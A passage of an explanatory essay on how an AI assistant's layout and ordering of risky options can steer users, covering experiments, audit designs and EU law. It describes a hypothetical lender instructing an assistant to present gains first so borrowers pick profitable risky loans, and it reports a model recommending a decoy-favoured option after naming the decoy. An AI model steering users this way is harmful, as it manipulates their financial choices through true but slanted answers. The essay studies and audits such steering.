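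The closest test replaced the stated probabilities with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, such as fifteen payoffs of 100 and five of 0. Every model's choices then followed expected value less closely. The change was moderate for GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and much larger for the conversational models. Some change is reasonable, since 20 payoffs aren't enough to distinguish a 33% chance of a payout from a 34% chance, but the format of information about risk can clearly affect a model's choices.

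The explanations proposed for people apply only partly to models. A model doesn't have to remember hidden numbers, because the whole question stays available to it. Even a list of 100 payoffs takes up a small part of what DeepSeek-Chat can read at once. Difficulty combining prizes with probabilities is a more plausible cause, at least for a model that answers immediately. A reasoning model can rearrange the numbers before it calculates, so a characteristic-based question should affect it less when one option is clearly worth more. When the expected values are equal, the calculation doesn't settle the choice, and the shopping results suggest that irrelevant details have the most influence in such cases.

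## How to present risky options fairly and test an assistant for steering

Mittone and Papi illustrate why their results matter with a lender that earns more from risky mortgages than from safe ones. To steer borrowers toward the risky ones, the lender could describe its mortgages in terms of gains and build a website that shows one characteristic at a time for all the loans. They suggest that a regulator could respond by requiring alternative-based presentation, which shows all the characteristics of each loan together.

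A lender would only have to add a line to an assistant's instructions to have it tell borrowers how much each loan could save them before telling them how much more each could cost. Every sentence would be true, so nobody could detect the steering from a single answer.

Both the lender's plan and the regulator's remedy depend on borrowers seeing only gains. Mittone and Papi accept that no real product guarantees a gain, but argue that presentation can make a return look almost certain. When their participants saw losses, they took more risk with the alternative-based display. A regulator that required this display for every mortgage could therefore encourage the risk-taking it wanted to prevent.

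A dishonest lender also has stronger tools than layout, such as the outright recommendations that Greubel and colleagues tested. Layout would mainly appeal to a firm that wants to influence customers without making a recommendation it might later have to justify.

Most layout effects in assistants are probably accidental. A model may compare options by characteristic because the user's question was framed that way, or because similar answers were common in its training data. Other cases fall between accident and design, as when a firm might test two versions of its assistant and keep the one that sells more of a profitable loan, without knowing that the layout made the difference. According to the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, an AI system can also learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or from training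 on human feedback, without anyone intending it.

A designer's intent matters for blame, but the borrower ends up with the same mortgage whether or not the designer meant to steer them. A standard of fairness therefore has to cover both what users choose and what the designer intended.

### What would count as fair

One objection is that no order is neutral, because something has to come first, even in a table. If every layout influences people, it seems unfair to call any particular one steering.

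Every answer has an order, but some orders may influence people much more than others. In Mittone and Papi's experiment with small losses, people who saw one whole option at a time took about as much risk as people who saw everything at once. Only the group that saw the information by characteristic differed. A firm can also choose an order for reasons unrelated to its profits. Judging which order is better requires a standard, and there are at least three candidates.

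One standard is that users should make the same choices under every layout. This is the most practical standard because an auditor can check it without knowing what users want. But if choices differ, the test doesn't show which layout is at fault, and an assistant that pushes everyone towards the riskier option in every layout would pass. Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions, as they did in Liu and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment.

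One standard for judging a layout is whether choices **agree with the user's considered attitude to risk**, the attitude a person would hold after thinking calmly about how much they can afford to lose. This standard is closest to what a good human adviser aims for, and it can sometimes identify the worse layout. About 60% of the participants in Mittone and Papi's 2020 experiment were risk averse in the hidden-bomb task. If all of them had always chosen the safest lottery and everyone else the riskiest, the riskiness index would have been 0.40. The characteristic-based group scored 0.47, so some of its risk-averse members must have taken more risk than that attitude implies. The alternative-based group scored 0.29, which is below 0.40 and so doesn't show the same problem.

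The weakness is that risk attitudes are hard to measure. A single task gives a noisy estimate of a person's attitude, and in the robo-adviser trial, clients' stated attitudes depended on the order of the answers.

**Expected value** is a reasonable standard when stakes are small and choices repeat. *Choosing One at a Time?* (Basu and Savani, 2017) uses it for small gambles, citing the economist Matthew Rabin's argument that a small win or loss hardly changes a person's wealth, so it shouldn't change how much the next euro is worth to them. Repetition also evens out luck. In a single play of the running example, the standard deviation is 3.20 euros for the safer option and 9.16 euros for the riskier one. Over 100 plays, the standard deviation of the average payout falls to 0.32 and 0.92 euros.

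Expected value doesn't distinguish between the options in the running example, because both are worth 8 euros on average. Basu and Savani add that people should take the less variable of two options with the same expected value, which would make the safer option correct for everyone. That rule is hard to reconcile with the claim that small risks shouldn't matter, and it disregards the preferences of people who enjoy a gamble. Expected value is also a poor guide to choices about a pension or an operation, which nobody gets to repeat 100 times.

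A sensible compromise is to use the first standard to flag possible problems and the user's considered attitude to risk to decide what to change. Expected value is useful for decisions such as whether to buy extended warranties on household appliances.

### Whole options, side by side

Presenting each option as a whole is the safeguard that Mittone and Papi's gains-only results support most directly. It also keeps each prize close to its probability, which people seem to prefer when they search freely. However, the effect reverses with small losses, and another weakness appears when each option is on its own screen.

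Basu and Savani asked 294 people to make ten choices, each among five coin-toss gambles. The best gamble had the highest expected value and the smaller spread. For example, a gamble paying $10 or $20 was better than one paying $8 or $22. People who saw all five gambles on one screen chose the best one 62.7% of the time, compared with 46.3% for people who saw one gamble per screen and could go back and forth. Both groups saw each gamble in full, so the benefit came from seeing the gambles together.

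This is good evidence for using a table, or at least a compact answer that fits on one screen. Company websites don't always show options together. Basu and Savani found that three of ten large American life insurers showed their policies only on separate pages. All ten car manufacturers they checked had a comparison tool, but reaching it took an average of 2.7 clicks, compared with 1.1 for a page about a single car.

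Seeing all the options together helps more when people have attention to spare. The benefit shrank when Basu and Savani gave people a second task that competed for their thinking. Someone comparing funds on a phone while walking may gain little from a table, and a voice assistant can't show one.

An assistant could also give both layouts, first describing each option in full and then comparing the options on their worst and best results. Nobody appears to have tested this combination, but it could plausibly reduce the layout's effect on choices, because participants with the characteristic-based display chose more like the other groups when they had looked at both outcomes. However, the answer would be longer, and people who skim may read only the first layout.

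### Worst outcomes, frequencies and graphs

An answer can be accurate and still mention only the attractive end of the range. In *Risk Information and Retirement Investment Choices Under Prospect Theory*, Bateman, Lai and Stevens (2012) analysed hypothetical choices by 1,199 Australians with pension accounts. Participants ranked a portfolio with a guaranteed return of 2% a year after inflation, a growth fund with an average return of 4.5%, and an equal mixture of the two. The description of the risk varied. At the lowest risk level, for example, some read that the growth fund had a 1 in 20 chance of returning more than 25.5%, while others read that it had a 1 in 20 chance of returning less than −14%.

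| Description of the risk | Rankings with the guaranteed portfolio first |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 chance of a return above a stated figure | 16% |
| 1 in 20 chance of a return below a stated figure | 50% |
| 9 in 10 chance of a return between two figures | 27% |
| 1 in 10 chance of a return outside two figures | 31% |
| Graph of the range | 16% |

(The percentages are calculated from the published counts of rankings.)

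The gap between 16% and 50% is much larger than any layout effect in Mittone and Papi's experiments. The two groups received different facts, so the gap isn't a layout effect, but it is a strong reason to state the worst outcome as plainly as the best. Among people who read about both ends of the range, the share fell in between. That doesn't prove that 27% or 31% is the right share, and a vivid worst case could still make some people more cautious than they want to be.

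Relative risks can also make a benefit look larger than it is. A drug that lowers the risk of a stroke from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 "halves the risk", but it helps only one person in 1,000. Giving both absolute risks shows how small the benefit is. Natural frequencies express these risks as counts of people in a group, and they are easiest to compare when the group is the same size for every option.

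However, counting doesn't always make risk clearer. Bateman and colleagues measured how often people ranked the mixed portfolio best on one occasion and worst on another under the same description. The rate was 12.5% when the description gave the number of years in 20 with positive or negative returns, compared with 5.4% and 7.0% for the descriptions of one end of the range. At the time, Australia's pension regulator recommended giving the number of negative years. The problem is probably that this number doesn't show how bad those years are. An assistant that counts bad outcomes should also give their size.

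The graph in the table above showed the same range as the text, along with the guaranteed return, but people ranked the guaranteed portfolio first only about half as often with the graph as with the text. The comparison is rough because all participants saw the graph and only about a quarter saw each text version. Still, it would be a mistake to assume a picture is neutral.

People's choices also depend on whether a chart shows the probabilities or the prizes. Dambacher, Haffke and colleagues (2016), in *Graphs versus numbers*, had 37 people make 1,200 choices each between a likelier prize and a usually larger one. People took the likelier prize 75% of the time when pie charts showed the probabilities and numbers showed the prizes, and 85% of the time when the charts showed the prizes instead. The researchers had hoped that drawing the prizes would make people less cautious, but it did so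 only in their third experiment, which used icon arrays.

*Let's Gamble* (Bancilhon, Liu and Ottley, 2020) compared plain text with five kinds of chart in an experiment with 300 people. With icon arrays, the median sure amount that people considered as good as a gamble equaled the gamble's expected value. With plain text, it was less than 2% lower. Triangles and circles led to more gambling. If an assistant draws a chart, an icon array is probably the best choice, but plain numbers do almost as well.

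### Random order and questions about aims

Listing options in random order stops a firm from always putting its most profitable product first, but it only spreads the influence of order evenly across users. Each user still sees one order and may be swayed by it. Randomising the order of the options, while always giving each option's worst outcome before its best, would keep the benefit without hiding bad news.

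An assistant could also ask about the user's aims before it names any options. A user who has already said that they can't afford to lose more than 500 euros can check each option against that limit. The results of the best available test of an assistant that asks questions are not encouraging, although the test wasn't about attitudes to risk.

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research organisation, ran the trial in August 2025 with 3,793 adults in the UK and the US. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes four groups. One had no AI help, one could click for advice from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and one received Gemini's advice by default. The fourth used a "reflective" version that asked questions, such as what felt most important about the problem, instead of giving answers.

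Each scenario tested a well-known bias. In one, participants had already paid for a hotel meeting room when a better room became available for free. Those who had paid $300 chose the hotel more often than those who had paid $30, although the money was gone in both cases. In another, taxi drivers had taken the route that caused delays less often. They were more likely to abandon it if the passenger had missed a flight.

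| Bias | Measure | No AI | Advice by default | Reflective questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Rise in hotel choices after a large payment | 29 points | 16 points | 24 points |
| Outcome bias | Rise in choices of the worse route after bad luck | 32 points | 10 points | 25 points |
| Anchoring | Rise in the median estimate of daily US births after a high random number | 24,000 | 2,000 | about 20,000 |
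| Decoy | Fall in choices of the cheap subscription after adding an inferior option | 10 points | 30 points | 17 points |

Advice by default substantially reduced three of the four biases. The reflective version did not significantly change any of them, but it made people's answers to two similar moral dilemmas more consistent.

The decoy result is the most useful warning for designers because it shows that an answer can name a bias and still be affected by it. The model often identified the inferior magazine subscription as a decoy and explained that it pushed people towards the expensive one, then recommended the expensive one as the most logical choice. Adding "the order of these options may influence you" to an answer might therefore not help users.

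The benefits also disappeared when participants later faced similar decoy and sunk-cost problems without AI, with no significant differences between the groups. About 94% of those without AI finished the trial, compared with 70% of those who received advice by default and 65% of those with the reflective version. BIT calculated that, in the worst case, these dropouts could shrink or reverse some of the results.

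### Rewriting an answer

The following answer to a question about the running example contains no false statement:

> The top prize is 9.60 euros with Option A (80% chance) and 19.22 euros with Option B (40% chance), so Option B can win you twice as much. The consolation prize is 1.60 euros with Option A and 0.52 euros with Option B, a difference of only about a euro.

It puts the large prizes side by side, points out Option B's advantage and plays down its drawback. It also leaves the reader to work out that Option B pays 0.52 euros most of the time. A better answer would be:

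> Option A pays 1.60 euros 20 times in 100 and 9.60 euros 80 times in 100. Option B pays 0.52 euros 60 times in 100 and 19.22 euros 40 times in 100. Both pay 8 euros on average. Option B is three times as likely as Option A to pay its lower prize, and its higher prize is about twice as large as Option A's. Would you rather be fairly sure of a decent prize, or have a smaller chance of a much larger one?

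This version describes each option in full, states the lower prize first and uses the same denominator throughout. The only comparison includes both a drawback and an advantage of Option B. On a screen, a small table could replace the first two sentences. Another user should see Option B first.

The better answer still has an order, and starting with the lower prizes may make people more cautious. This effect needs to be tested.

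### A test with real users

A developer or an outside auditor could run such a test with the assistant itself. They would choose pairs of options with equal expected values and write eight versions of the answer for each pair, combining two layouts, two orders for the options and two orders for the outcomes. The assistant would show each participant one version, chosen at random, and make no recommendation. The main result would be the share of people who choose the riskier option under each layout.

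Each participant should make only one choice, because people rarely ask an assistant to compare dozens of similar gambles in a row. This makes the test more realistic but also larger. To compare a share $p_1$ under one layout with a share $p_2$ under the other, the number of people needed per layout is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

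The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Mittone and Papi's gains-only experiment suggests shares of 28% and 37%. With these shares, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4347 / 0.0081, or about 421. A slightly more exact version gives 424, so 425 people per layout is a reasonable target. With nine choices per person, about 95 people per layout would be enough.

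| Share choosing the riskier option | People needed per layout |
|---|---|
| 28% against 46% | about 110 |
| 28% against 37% | about 425 |
| 28% against 33% | about 1,330 |
| 28% against 30% | about 8,080 |

The auditor should analyse gains-only and mixed choices separately. In Mittone and Papi's experiments, the effects were equally large but in opposite directions, so pooling the two kinds of choice could show no effect. Testing both kinds properly would take about 1,700 people.

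The lack of a statistically significant difference between layouts doesn't show that an assistant is safe. With 425 people per layout, the margin of error on the difference is about ±6 percentage points. To show with reasonable confidence that the true difference is smaller than 5 points, an auditor would need about 1,400 people per layout. The auditor should choose the 5-point limit before seeing the results.

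Two problems could make the comparison unreliable. A model may not use the layout it was told to use, so someone has to check the transcripts. The auditor should still count each person in their assigned group, since dropping people who saw the wrong layout could leave two groups that differ in other ways. People may also abandon one version more often than another, as happened in BIT's trial, so the auditor should report how many finished each version.

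To look for deliberate steering by a firm, an auditor could collect a few hundred of the assistant's ordinary answers and record their layout. If the assistant compares the highest returns first mainly when the riskier product earns the firm more, that pattern is less likely to be accidental.

### The cheaper test without users

Testing the model alone costs much less. The auditor asks for a recommendation many times with Option A first, then many times with Option B first, keeping the wording and numbers the same. If the share of recommendations for the riskier option changes, the model is responding to the order of the options. The options in each pair should have equal or nearly equal expected values, because position affects models most when the options are closely matched.

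Developers can run this test automatically whenever they update the model, but it misses most of the ways layout can affect users. A model can recommend the same option every time and still describe the options in a way that influences the user. It can also pass by recommending the riskier option in both orders. Asking another model to play the user wouldn't solve this problem, because models and people respond differently to order and wording.

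The cheap test is best used first, since a model that fails it needs fixing before anyone pays for a test with 850 participants. A model that passes still needs that test with people.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) applies when a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must also materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. There must be a plausible causal link between the techniques, the distorted behaviour and the harm. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

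The lender's deliberate steering could meet the condition about techniques. The European Commission says manipulative techniques are typically designed to exploit cognitive biases. Its examples of subliminal techniques include misdirection, which draws attention to some content so that people don't notice other content.

The other conditions are harder to meet. The guidelines require a substantial impact on behaviour, so a layout that leaves every fact in view and changes 9 choices in 100 might not qualify. Financial harm counts, and its severity, duration and the number of people affected all matter. Losing half a euro in a lottery is clearly not harmful enough, but taking on a mortgage that can't be repaid might be.

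The ban covers systems that have a manipulative effect even if nobody intended it, but an unintended layout effect would probably fall outside it. The guidelines exclude manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", provided that the company has taken appropriate precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely. A company would have trouble relying on this exclusion if its own tests showed that a layout led many people into unaffordable loans and it kept the layout anyway. Not knowing about the harm because it ran no tests would be only a partial defence, since under the guidelines, it also matters what harm the company could reasonably have foreseen.

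Other readings also suggest that the ban is narrow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the threshold is high and partly subjective. Under *Recital 29* of the Act, common and legitimate commercial practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with the law. In *Regulating AI*, Zhong et al. (2024) draw on psychology and behavioural economics to propose revisions intended to make the protection more effective.

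The details could still change. *Prohibited practices*, a page by Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the Commission's guidelines are not binding and that each case needs its own assessment. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the EU's 2026 amendments to the Act delayed some duties and widened the restrictions on harmful uses unrelated to layout, such as intimate deepfakes.

Consumer law is more likely to apply to an ordinary layout effect. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, as the Commission explains it, a practice only has to be likely to affect an average consumer's decision to buy. The EU's Court of Justice has also held that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts that decision. A regulator could use a test like the one above as evidence and would not have to show significant harm.

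Financial rules go further and prescribe part of the layout. EU law requires investment firms to give clients information that is fair, clear and not misleading, and to indicate the risks prominently whenever they mention the benefits. Sellers of many packaged investment products must provide a key information document with a table of possible results, ordered from the worst scenario to the best. Mortgage lenders must provide a standard sheet for each loan, which must illustrate how high the costs could go if the rate is variable.

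Each of these documents describes one product completely, so EU law already requires something close to an alternative-based presentation with prominently displayed risks. But a customer may choose a product while talking to an assistant, before opening the document. The general duty to be fair and clear covers what an investment firm's own assistant tells clients. How far that duty applies to a general-purpose assistant whose provider sells no investments is less certain.

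For medical choices, the closest equivalent is a set of criteria called the International Patient Decision Aid Standards. Under these standards, developers should show the positive and negative features of each option in equal detail, and balance the order, fonts and display of statistics. They should also give probabilities with the same denominator and time period, and describe outcomes in both positive and negative terms. An unintended layout effect could therefore count as a flaw under these standards even if it broke no law. However, the standards are voluntary, and a general-purpose assistant that compares two drugs is not usually offered as a decision aid.
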